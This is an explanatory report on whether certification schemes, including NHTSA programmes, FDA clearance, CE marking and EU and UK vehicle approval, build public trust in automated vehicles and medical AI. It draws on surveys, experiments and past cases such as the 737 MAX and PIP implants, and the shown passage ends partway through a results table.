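# Does certification produce public trust in automated vehicles and medical AI?

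## How certification is supposed to create trust

Certification is a statement by a named body, the issuer, that a product, organisation or person meets a stated requirement. Lifts, electrical goods and aircraft parts have carried certificates for decades, and most people who use them have never read one. Two newer candidates are automated vehicles (cars that do some or all of their own driving) and medical AI (software that helps to read scans, reach diagnoses or choose treatments). In both fields, regulators and companies want certification to build public trust as well as weed out bad products. They reason that if a competent body checks a system and says so publicly, people will trust the system and use it.

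The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan to expand the industry that checks AI systems, argues that such checks can raise confidence in AI and so support adoption and economic growth. In an earlier roadmap, the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) chose a more careful goal, "justified trust", and looked for lessons in older fields such as product safety.

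In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025). Companies with self-driving cars would submit their safety arguments, pay for an independent assessment and report regularly. Here too, one aim was to help firms build public trust, which NHTSA conceded "is often difficult to establish" for such vehicles. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2024) highlighted that remark. Yet NHTSA also wrote that acceptance "would not be an assurance of safety". It would mean only that the applicant had documented its engineering and had the staff and resources to deal with problems. These statements do not strictly contradict each other, since openness might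 earn some trust by itself, but a member of the public who saw "accepted by NHTSA" on a car door would probably have read more into it than NHTSA meant. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026, citing the comments it had received and progress on its other work on automated driving.

### From the check to a change in behaviour

For certification to work as its supporters hope, five things have to happen:

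1. The check measures safety.
2. People notice the result.
3. They believe the issuer.
4. Their trust in the system rises.
5. They behave differently.

People drop out at each step between noticing a certificate and acting on it, and the losses multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 people in 100 notice a certificate, half of those believe the issuer, and one in five of the believers goes from unwilling to willing. That leaves 4 people in 100. If half of them ever act on it, the certificate has changed what 2 people in 100 do, even if nobody was stubborn or irrational.

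Whether the check measures safety is an engineering question, and for these products engineers have not settled it. NHTSA wrote in its proposal that the data, methods and metrics needed for performance standards for self-driving systems do not yet exist, and that current tests cannot conclusively determine whether such a system is safe. The UK government concedes that the quality of the AI checks now on sale is unclear and that the technical standards behind them are still developing. It cites an estimate by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that up to 38% of AI governance tools may rely on metrics that could themselves cause harm. (What particular vehicle and medical approvals attest varies a good deal.)

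In medicine, the hardest step may be noticing that AI is being used. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted in June 2026. Of these, 46% were not sure whether a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care, 37% thought not, and 16% said yes. Even among those who said yes, only 22% felt they understood very or extremely well how the provider had used it. Yet 72% of respondents called it very or extremely important that providers tell them. A patient who does not know that software read the scan cannot ask who certified that software. Passengers in a driverless taxi can see that nobody is driving, but they can easily be unaware of the vehicle's certification.

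The UK government reports that the public cares as much about which organisation does the checking as about how it checks. *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles* (Kaufman, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. In the study, 1,457 young adults, mostly people connected with one undergraduate institution, answered a long questionnaire on personality, driving habits, attitudes and much else. Machine-learning models trained to predict from the answers how much each person trusted automated vehicles classified people correctly 85.8% of the time. Trust in institutions (technology companies, carmakers and regulators) was among the strongest predictors, along with the risks and benefits people saw in the vehicles and their past experience of them. Personality and driving style mattered much less. But a predictor need not be a cause. People who like self-driving cars may think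 better of the regulator because it lets the cars onto the road, in which case a regulator's certificate would do little to build trust among everyone else.

Researchers differ somewhat on the last two steps, from higher trust to different behaviour. Kaufman and colleagues treat trust as a precondition because someone who does not trust the car will not get in, so even a perfectly safe car could fail to find riders. Scharowski's (2024) psychology dissertation from Basel, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a looser connection, in which trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. People sometimes use things they distrust, and they don't always use things they trust, for instance because they already own a car.

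People can notice a certificate, believe it, feel reassured and get into the vehicle even if the check behind the certificate did not measure safety. The public cannot see whether it did, so a finding that certificates raise trust does not show whether the certified systems deserved that trust.

### Trust, trustworthiness, acceptance and calibrated trust

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system whose workings they cannot check. Scharowski uses a similar definition, the standard one from the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See, in which trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could get hurt. Both definitions require uncertainty. Scharowski quotes the sociologist Georg Simmel, who wrote that "the omniscient needs no trust, the completely ignorant cannot trust". A certificate is for people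 between these two extremes, who know a little about a system and cannot find out the rest.

Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that reliance, whatever people think of it. A widely used model of trust between people divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, which Lee and See adapted for machines as what the machine does, how it works and why it was built. People outside the company can't see these things directly, so they rely on cues such as a friend's account of a ride, a news story about a crash or a label. Scharowski suggests that a certification label may work mainly as a cue to integrity, because it signals that the maker follows rules and ethical standards. If so, the label signals something different from a car's ability to brake in time, and a buyer could easily confuse the two.

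Acceptance is willingness to let a technology be used, including by others. Someone may be content for driverless taxis to operate elsewhere in their city without ever intending to ride in one. A certificate might raise acceptance without changing personal trust, so studies that measure only one cannot show how certification affects the other.

Calibrated trust is trust that is higher where a system is safer and lower where it is less safe. "Safe" is a matter of degree and of comparison, usually with a human driver or an unaided doctor, but two rows are enough to show what can go wrong:

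| | People trust it | People do not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe system** | Trust fits: people get the benefit | Disuse: people give up a safer ride or a better diagnosis |
| **Unsafe system** | Misuse: people rely on it and suffer crashes or wrong diagnoses | Distrust fits: people stay away |

"Misuse" and "disuse" are the usual terms in research on automation. Scharowski's example of misuse is a person who lets a self-driving car drive in severe weather it cannot handle, and the example of disuse is a person who will not let it make a routine trip in perfect conditions.

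A certificate that raises trust moves people from the right-hand column to the left in both rows. Whether that is good on balance depends on what share of certified systems are safe, and so belong in the top row, and on how the two harms compare. If relying on an unsafe system does ten times as much harm as avoiding a safe one, persuading people to trust certified systems does more good than harm only if more than ten in eleven of those systems, about 91%, are safe. If the two harms were equal, more than half would be enough. CDEI's word "justified" matters because more trust is an improvement only if the check behind it is good enough.

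### Which car people have in mind

People often have the wrong system in mind when they say how much they trust automated cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, but a human must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. This is driver assistance, and it covers nearly all the automation in cars that people can buy. At Level 3 the car drives under set conditions and the human must take over on request. (California allowed Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system only on highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour.) At Level 4 the car does all the driving within set conditions with no human supervising, which is what "driverless vehicle" means. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere. Polls that ask about "self-driving cars" without specifying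 a level leave respondents to pick one. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* cites an older figure from the American Automobile Association: 22% of Americans expected driver-assistance systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car with no supervision. The market researchers J.D. Power found that 58% of Americans could correctly define full automation in 2026, up from 43% two years earlier, according to Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (2026). The other 42% may have a different system in mind when they answer questions about "trust in automated vehicles".

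### What each kind of evidence can show

Opinion polls measure what a population thinks. With a properly drawn sample, pollsters can attach a margin of error, and if they keep the wording fixed they can track opinion over years. Polls are weak evidence of causes. If people who have heard of a certificate trust the vehicle more, the certificate may have increased their trust, or they may have heard of it because they already liked such vehicles.

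A randomised survey experiment avoids this problem. Researchers describe a vehicle to all respondents, mention a certificate to a randomly chosen group, and compare the trust that the two groups report. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the certificate. But the researchers tell everyone in that group about the certificate, and no issuer reaches everyone in practice. In the invented example above, where only 40 people in 100 noticed the certificate, an experiment would find 10 in 100 becoming willing instead of 4.

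In a conjoint experiment, people choose between invented options, such as two taxi services whose price, waiting time, safety record and certificate vary at random. Researchers then estimate each feature's average marginal component effect, which is how much changing that feature changes the chance that people choose an option, averaged over the other features. Respondents weigh the certificate against things they care about, and they find it harder to guess what the researchers are after. But many such surveys make people pick one of the two options even if they would never ride in either, so a certificate can strongly affect their choices without persuading anyone new to ride.

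Before-and-after comparisons measure trust or use on either side of a real event, such as an approval or a crash. Their main advantage is that people notice the event as much or as little as they normally would. But other things that happened in the same weeks could also explain a change. A comparison group, such as a city the event did not affect, helps if trust or use would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both places. Researchers have to argue for that assumption because they cannot observe it.

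Observed behaviour, such as who books a ride, grabs the wheel or rejects the software's reading of a scan, comes closest to what companies and regulators want to know, but it is a poor measure of trust. A passenger may take a driverless taxi because it is cheaper and feel tense the whole way. If patients do not know that their clinic uses AI, their visits are not evidence of whether they trust AI. Scharowski criticises studies that define trust as the share of cases in which people follow the machine's advice, because that is reliance, and researchers who confuse the two can get results that seem to conflict.

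Scharowski's dissertation cites one estimate that 89% of publications on how people work with AI measure trust by questionnaire, and another that more than half of the studies reword the original questions. Nobody had thoroughly tested the common questionnaires for use with AI until a validation study in the same dissertation. Two studies that report "trust" may not have measured the same thing, so small differences between their results deserve little weight.

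### Answers about products people have never used

Nearly all the survey evidence has a further weakness, which is that most respondents are imagining the product. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reported that 93% of US adults had never ridden in one. The survey wording, printed in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), defines a driverless car as one "that drives itself without a driver" but does not specify the company, the street, the fare or any certificate. Respondents fill in those details from news stories and films, and a wrong answer has no consequences for them. Someone who tells a pollster they would not ride may decide differently when it is raining and a friend rode last week. Respondents can also overstate their willingness, since it is easy to say that one would try something.

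In one poll, only 5% of adults who had never ridden in a driverless car felt extremely or very comfortable with the idea, against 40% of those who had. The ride may have reassured them, or they may already have been comfortable. Both are probably true to some extent, but a single poll cannot separate the two explanations.

In February 2026, 71% of US adults said they would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless vehicle (5,119 respondents, margin of error 1.6 points). In a national poll of 1,007 adults commissioned by the Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) that January, 42% were open to AI as part of their care, and 51% had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. Respondents may have had different tools in mind for the two questions, such as a hospital's system for the first and a chatbot on their phone for the second. Even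 so, at least 9% of adults had relied on AI for an important health decision without being open to it as part of their care.

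## What vehicle and medical approvals actually attest

A survey respondent who reads that a car or a diagnostic program is "approved" has to guess what the approval covers. In Europe, a testing body has normally tested the car before an authority approves it. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own cars, and no official has to inspect one before customers use it. Medical approvals vary about as much, sometimes within a single agency.

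### Self-certification in the United States

No US official approves a new car model before it goes on sale. Under self-certification, the maker checks its design against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags, and certifies to the dealer that the vehicle complies. The law bars anyone from issuing the certificate if, using reasonable care, they have reason to know that it is false or misleading, as the association of state vehicle-licensing agencies noted in comments to NHTSA (AAMVA, 2021).

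The maker doesn't have to run the official tests either. NHTSA (2020) restated its long-held position that the test procedures in the standards govern the agency's own testing, and that a maker doesn't have to design vehicles to be testable that way. This matters for a car with no steering wheel, because some procedures are written for a vehicle that someone steers.

NHTSA checks vehicles after they go on sale and does not license them beforehand, so it has no licence to revoke. It can test cars, investigate defects and order recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain automated-vehicle crashes.

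No federal standard covers how well software drives. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency began work on performance requirements for automated driving only in March 2026. In September, the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* still listed the first standards for "automated vehicle competency" as forthcoming. Most driverless vehicles so far have kept their steering wheels and pedals, so they meet the existing standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). Such a car can carry a valid federal certificate even though no federal official has examined its driving.

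Cars without those controls are harder to fit within the rules, and two companies have recently taken different routes. Zoox, which Amazon owns, asked for an exemption. To grant one, NHTSA must publish the application, take public comments, and find that the exemption serves the public interest and that the vehicle meets one of four legal grounds, such as being at least as safe overall as a car that complies. *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (Popa, 2026) reports that on July 30, 2026 Zoox won the first exemption that lets a company charge for rides in a purpose-built taxi with no steering wheel. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of them over two years, according to *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (ABC News, 2026), but it still needs state and local permission. NHTSA now ties such exemptions to what the software can currently do, and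 can widen or change the terms as the software develops.

Tesla certified its own car instead. On September 3 it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached pedals, steering wheel or mirrors, and told NHTSA that the vehicle complied with every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, and its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) lists among its questions how far the certification relied on treating some standards as not applicable. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) quotes no finding against Tesla. NHTSA's investigations usually take 4 to 18 months, so this one may not end before 2027. Meanwhile the United States has two taxis without steering wheels, one that went through a public review and one that relies on its maker's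 reading of the rules, and a passenger would have trouble telling which was which.

### California's permits

States license drivers, write traffic law and set insurance rules. By February 2026, 43 of them had passed laws on automated vehicles. If a federal safety standard already covers a feature, any state standard for it must be identical. So a state permit mostly concerns whether and how a company may operate.

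Two California agencies issue permits for automated vehicles. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues them in stages, first for testing with a safety driver, then for testing without one, then for deployment. To get a deployment permit, a company describes the roads and conditions where the vehicle will drive, shows that it can pay $5 million in damages, gives the police a plan for dealing with the vehicle, and certifies that it has found the vehicle safe through its own tests. The DMV reviews this material but does not conduct its own driving test. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi-like services and asks for a passenger safety plan.

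A permit therefore shows that officials read the company's argument and did not object to it. This is a stronger check than the federal one, though much of the evidence is still the company's own statements. A permit is also easier to withdraw. In October 2023 the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' taxi company, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

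### Type approval in Europe and authorisation in Britain

In the European Union, a carmaker needs approval before it sells a new type of car. It applies to one national authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, and a testing organisation designated by the authority runs or witnesses the tests. If the authority grants type approval, the carmaker can sell that type in every member state and issues a certificate of conformity with each car. The authority keeps checking that the cars leaving the factory match the approved type, and it can withdraw approval if they do not.

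In 2022 the EU extended this system to fully automated vehicles. The maker must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The authority audits how the company manages safety. The vehicle must also pass track and road tests, where people outside the company watch it drive, but only in situations the testers select. At first, the EU limited these approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

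Much of European type approval rests on United Nations regulations, under which dozens of countries accept one another's approvals. On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle-rules body adopted its first regulation for driverless vehicles, along with a parallel text for countries that do not use type approval, such as the United States. The proposal that NHTSA sought comments on in January covered the maker's safety management system, safety case, test environment and monitoring of vehicles after sale. The United States voted in favour, but the requirements will not bind anyone there unless it writes them into its own standards. No maker can hold an approval under the new regulation yet, because member countries have six months to object to it.

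Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a different legal test. A vehicle needs the usual type approval and then a separate authorisation from the transport secretary, who must be satisfied that it can drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A named company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. The Act also lets ministers reserve certain words and symbols for authorised vehicles, so a firm selling driver assistance could commit an offence by calling it self-driving. The other vehicle regimes described here deal less with what buyers will think they are getting.

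The Act is not yet fully in force. In June 2025 the government said it would bring forward permits for small taxi and bus-like pilots to spring 2026 and put the full regime into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, nobody will hold a full authorisation before then, and it is unclear how strictly ministers will interpret "careful and competent".

### Why no approval measures the death rate in advance

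People who ask whether a driverless car is safe often mean whether it kills fewer people than human drivers do. No regime measures this before launch, because it would take too many test miles. Nessler, Fischer and colleagues, in *Admission Certification for Digital Pilots in Public Traffic*, go through a calculation that the research institute RAND published in 2016, when the US had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a driverless car were exactly that dangerous, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be roughly e^(−0.0000000109 × *n*), which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches about 275 million. A company would need to drive that many miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its car is no worse than a human driver.

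RAND estimated that showing an automated car's death rate is 20% lower than human drivers' would take about 11 billion miles, because the two rates are so close. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 518 years to cover that distance. The result would hold only for the software version that drove those miles, and companies update their software often.

Nessler and colleagues propose that an independent body test each driverless system for one limited use, mostly in simulation, where many miles can be driven at little cost and the software can stay fixed. They acknowledge that simulated roads differ from real ones and that experts would have to judge how much this matters in each case. Several of them work for TÜV Austria, a company that sells testing and certification, so they have an interest in the proposal, but their point about the numbers holds regardless.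 An authority that has to decide before launch must rely on indirect signs, such as sound engineering, good management and passing tests in selected scenarios. Injuries and minor crashes are more common than deaths, so they can be used to assess safety much sooner, though only once the cars are on the road.

### FDA clearance and FDA approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, and that includes software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment. The company runs the studies, and FDA staff review what it submits. There are three main routes to market:

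| Route | When a maker uses it | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent": it has the same intended use, and any technical differences do not make it less safe or effective |
| De Novo classification | The risk is low or moderate, and no similar device exists | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given suitable controls such as required testing and labelling |
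| Premarket approval | The device is in the highest-risk class | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness in its own right, usually from clinical trials |

The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*). The great majority came through clearance, which compares a new device with an earlier one. For example, a company selling software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans has to show that it works about as well as an earlier program, often by running it on stored scans that experts have already read. The company does not usually have to show that patients do better when doctors use the software. The earlier program may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still earlier one, so after several such steps a new device can be far removed from any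 device tested in a clinical trial.

This is reasonable for simple devices, since nobody gains from a new trial of every thermometer. It works less well for a label that patients are supposed to read. US regulations bar companies from suggesting that clearance amounts to official approval, and treat such claims as misbranding. Most patients have presumably never heard of the distinction. Bracic and colleagues surveyed 3,000 US adults about AI that diagnoses a rash, describing each system as "FDA approved" or not. That wording is sensible for the public, but few AI devices on the market are approved in the strict sense. If the word "approved" reassures people, companies whose products are only cleared probably benefit somewhat too.

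A De Novo decision can rest on stronger evidence. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist. The company had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, where it detected 87% of those who had more than mild disease and gave a correct negative result for 91% of those who did not. Its accuracy may still differ at a clinic with another mix of patients or less practised staff.

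The largest gap in FDA authorisation is that it does not measure how software performs at a particular hospital. Some medical AI also never reaches the FDA, because not all of it counts as a device under the agency's rules. Hundreds of US hospitals were using a sepsis warning tool from Epic, the medical-records company, without FDA review when University of Michigan researchers checked it against the records of about 27,700 of their own patients. They reported in 2021 that it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. When they compared patients with sepsis to patients without it, the tool gave the higher risk score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time. Epic's own figure was between 76% and 83%, and guessing would score 50%.

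Bracic and colleagues point out that hospitals can catch this sort of failure by checking software locally, but that many cannot afford to. The FDA can order a recall or withdraw an approval, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and a missed diagnosis is much harder to notice than a crashed taxi. A company may now agree on a plan with the FDA in advance and then update its software within the plan's limits without a new application. This lets it fix faults quickly, but the version running in a hospital may not be the one the FDA reviewed.

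### The CE mark

A CE mark on a medical device is the maker's declaration that the device meets EU law. For the lowest-risk class, the maker can generally make this declaration without an outside check. For higher-risk classes, which include most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, the maker must first hire a notified body, a private organisation that a national government has designated to check compliance.

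The notified body audits the maker's quality system, meaning its procedures for design, production and complaints. It also reviews technical files and clinical evidence for every device in the highest risk class and a sample of those in the middle classes. Its certificate lasts up to five years, though in December 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping that limit. The notified body must revisit the maker at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate, and national authorities can take a device off the market. Some of these devices will also face extra requirements under the EU AI Act.

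A four-digit number beside a CE mark shows that a notified body was involved and identifies which one. Few patients would know to look for it, and software may have no box to print it on. Like FDA review, the notified body's check covers the product in general, not how it performs in a particular hospital. Unlike with the FDA, the maker chooses which notified body reviews its product. The maker also pays the body's fees, so a body known for being strict could lose customers. The EU counters this by having governments supervise the notified bodies.

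### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification has a long record of success, and its best-known recent failure is the 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the plane in March 2017 as a modified version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, so the review, like an FDA clearance, concentrated on what had changed. Boeing employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf, under a delegation system the agency had used for years.

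One of the changes was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. A reading from a single sensor could trigger it. During development, Boeing raised how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but some of the FAA engineers reviewing its safety were still using the lower figure. Pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

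After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and the certificate stayed in force while Boeing worked on the software. A US House committee later blamed both Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided what training the aircraft required. Even with that deception, a stronger check might have caught the design fault.

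Other regulators lost confidence in the aircraft before the FAA did. China grounded it a day after the second crash and the European Union a day later, while the FAA was still vouching for it. The FAA followed on March 13, 2019 and let the aircraft return in November 2020. European regulators used to accept most of the FAA's findings on American aircraft, but this time they did their own review before agreeing to its return.

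The evidence on passengers is thinner. In a spring 2019 Barclays survey of 1,765 fliers in North America and Europe, 44% said they would wait a year or more before flying on a MAX, and 52% said they would choose a different aircraft if they could. Boeing's own research that year reportedly found that 40% of regular fliers were unwilling to board one. Both surveys came before the FAA recertified the aircraft, so neither shows whether recertification reassured anybody. Bookings don't show this either, because airlines brought the MAX back during the pandemic, when people were avoiding flying in general.

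In surveys, two in five people say they would avoid the Boeing 737 MAX, but nothing suggests that nearly as many do. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024, the travel site Kayak reported that use of its filter for excluding the model rose about fifteenfold from the month before. Few people had been using the filter, though, so the number may still have been small. Airlines now fly well over a thousand of these aircraft, and most passengers probably never check which model they have booked.

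### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants with a CE mark. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, had audited its quality system since 1997. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its files, and hid the evidence when auditors came. TÜV Rheinland made this easy by visiting only eight times in ten years and announcing every visit. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then about 300,000 women or more, in dozens of countries, had PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

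It was harder to decide whether TÜV Rheinland had failed at its job. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the law in force at the time did not generally require a notified body to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, unless it had evidence that something was wrong. If TÜV Rheinland had looked at PIP's purchasing records, it might have noticed that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found the firm negligent in 2021. The current rule on unannounced visits is largely a response to the scandal.

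Women with PIP implants had reason to think that somebody had checked what the implants contained, but the auditors had checked a set of procedures, on days when PIP expected them. Safety cases and management audits for driverless vehicles have the same weakness, because a company can mislead a regulator who works mainly from its documents. Britain's criminal penalties for false safety information address the motive to lie, but someone still has to find the lies, which in PIP's case took more than a decade from the first audit.

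### Web seals and adverse selection

A certificate can mislead even when nobody lies to the certifier. If a seal is easy to get and customers believe in it, the firms that gain most from it are the ones customers would otherwise avoid. Economists call this adverse selection. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested for it in website privacy seals, mainly those of TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer.

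He tested whether trustworthy sites were more likely than untrustworthy ones to carry a seal, because only then is a seal evidence that a site is trustworthy. To identify trustworthy sites, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems visited websites, entered a different email address in each form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs they offered to check for spyware. He then compared about half a million of the most popular sites with the issuers' membership lists as of January 2006.

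Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 (2.5%) of the 528,457 sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and whether it was commercial. It shrank but was still statistically significant when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail the automated tests in more ways.

TRUSTe's seal had also become less reliable. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. This trend is approximate because Edelman judged the early members by their later conduct. TRUSTe relied heavily on what sites reported about themselves and charged them up to $7,999 a year. It had withdrawn two seals in ten years and had required no changes in response to the 3,416 complaints it had received from the public since 2003.

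TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every site it certified had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because he and TRUSTe were measuring different things. TRUSTe's rules mainly concerned whether a site disclosed what it did with personal data. One certified site's privacy policy allowed it to share email addresses, and a test address there received 485 emails in a week. That site could satisfy a disclosure rule and still be one most users would want to avoid. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he discloses, which is a reason for some caution about his measure.

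A stricter issuer did better, though the evidence is weak. BBBOnLine, a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. With so few untrustworthy sites, the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. The issuer had awarded only 631 seals, struggled with a backlog and later closed the programme to new applicants.

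Adverse selection can occur only in a scheme that firms choose to join. Every maker of high-risk medical devices must pass the FDA or a notified body, so a weak firm cannot get the label while stronger firms go without it. Voluntary schemes for driverless vehicles are more exposed to the problem. NHTSA has invited companies to publish safety self-assessments since 2017, and 33 had submitted them by March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Companies write these themselves, much as TRUSTe's members described their own practices. The independent assessment in NHTSA's withdrawn AV STEP proposal was closer to BBBOnLine's approach and would probably have deterred some of the weaker applicants. Nobody has shown that less safe vehicle companies are more likely to seek such recognition. A test like Edelman's would require crash rates for firms inside and outside a scheme, and there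 are still too few firms for that.

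## How certification affects stated trust in automated vehicles

Very few experiments vary certification or regulation for automated vehicles and measure how people respond. Two conjoint experiments include certification or approval among several other features. One randomised experiment tests new federal rules that include a certificate for the driver rather than the car. Another varies whether the cars met federal safety requirements. Two more vary how a text describes the technology or its maker, and involve no certifying body.

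Nobody seems to have run the simplest test, which is to tell one random group that a named authority has approved a particular driverless taxi, tell another group nothing about approval, and compare their trust. About 400 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a small effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. Andor (2024), in *Risk Perception of Autonomous Driving, Policy Acceptance*, registered a German survey experiment with 3,000 respondents, but it varies what people read about the risks of automated cars, not whether anyone has approved them.

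### Outside assurance and the maker's own

The smallest experiment, with 220 people, is the one that compares a certifier with the company itself. In *Building Trust in Intelligent Automation*, Koester and Salge (2020) used a conjoint experiment to compare five kinds of "structural assurance", the laws, guarantees and other arrangements that make a product seem safe to rely on: technical, provider, legal, certifier and social protection. They concluded that legal and certifier protection, which come from outside the company, may build more initial trust than the manufacturer's own efforts. This would make sense if people discount a company's praise of its own car. It also fits the finding of Kaufman and colleagues that people who trust institutions also tend to trust the vehicles.

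Koester and Salge grouped respondents who had made similar choices, and the advantage of outside assurance was especially marked in some clusters. With 220 respondents, four equal clusters would hold 55 people each, so estimates for any one cluster must be rough. Clustering methods also produce groups even when the population has no such divisions. The finding that people differ in which assurances they value is therefore more reliable than any particular division of them into types.

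Koester and Salge's conjoint study, like any other, shows only relative preferences, so a company can't conclude from it that a certificate will win over doubters.

Surveys without random assignment are weaker evidence still, but one is useful here. *An Empirical Study on the Structural Assurance Mechanism for Trust Building* (2024) surveyed 548 people in major cities on China's eastern coast. It asked about safety and other technical features, government support and media coverage, and respondents' own knowledge of the cars and how easy they expected them to be to use. The personal factors were more strongly associated with trust than the technical or social assurances were. People who thought the cars were more autonomous trusted them less, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Because knowledge was not randomly assigned, people who already like the cars may simply have read more about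 them, though any certificate would also have to influence people who already have opinions.

### A certificate for the driver

The most detailed evidence on regulation comes from an experiment published in 2025. The researchers first asked 19 police officers and three injury lawyers which rules would make the public more comfortable with self-driving vehicles, and the group proposed nine. After three rounds of scoring and discussion, by which point 11 participants remained, two rules ranked highest. One would require cars to display a visible signal whenever they were driving themselves. The other would require users to earn a periodic certificate showing that they understood how and when to use the technology.

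This certificate is for the driver, like the extra licence a motorcyclist needs, and does not show how well the car's software drives. The rule makes sense for cars whose human driver has to stay alert or take over on request, but nobody in a driverless taxi would hold such a certificate. The results do not show what would happen if a regulator certified the car.

The researchers then recruited 1,412 US adults, representative of the country by age, sex and ethnicity, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The control group answered questions without considering any new rule. The other three imagined that NHTSA had required the signal, the driver's certificate, or both. Everyone first read about NHTSA's current guidelines. The researchers removed 90 responses from people who failed a comprehension question about this material or their assigned rule, so the results describe only people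 who noticed and understood the rule.

Respondents said how much they trusted NHTSA to regulate the technology, the technology to work correctly, and other drivers to know how and when to use it. The measure of acceptance was how comfortable they were, on a scale from 1 to 5, with letting the technology operate on public roads, in their city and on freeways. None of these questions covered whether they would ride in such a car themselves.

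The table shows how much each rule changed answers compared with the control group, after adjusting for age, income, education, driving habits and other characteristics. Each party includes people who lean towards it.

| Rule and outcome | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Signal: trust in NHTSA | +0.208 | +0.898 |
| Signal: trust in the technology | −0.267 | −0.026 (no clear effect) |
| Signal: acceptance | −0.072 (no clear effect) | +0.581 |
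| Driver's certificate: trust in NHTSA | +0.059 (no clear effect) | +0.556 |
| Driver's certificate: trust in other drivers | +0.333 (one figure for both parties) | +0.333 (one figure for both parties) |
| Driver's certificate: acceptance | +0.145 (borderline) | +0.385 |

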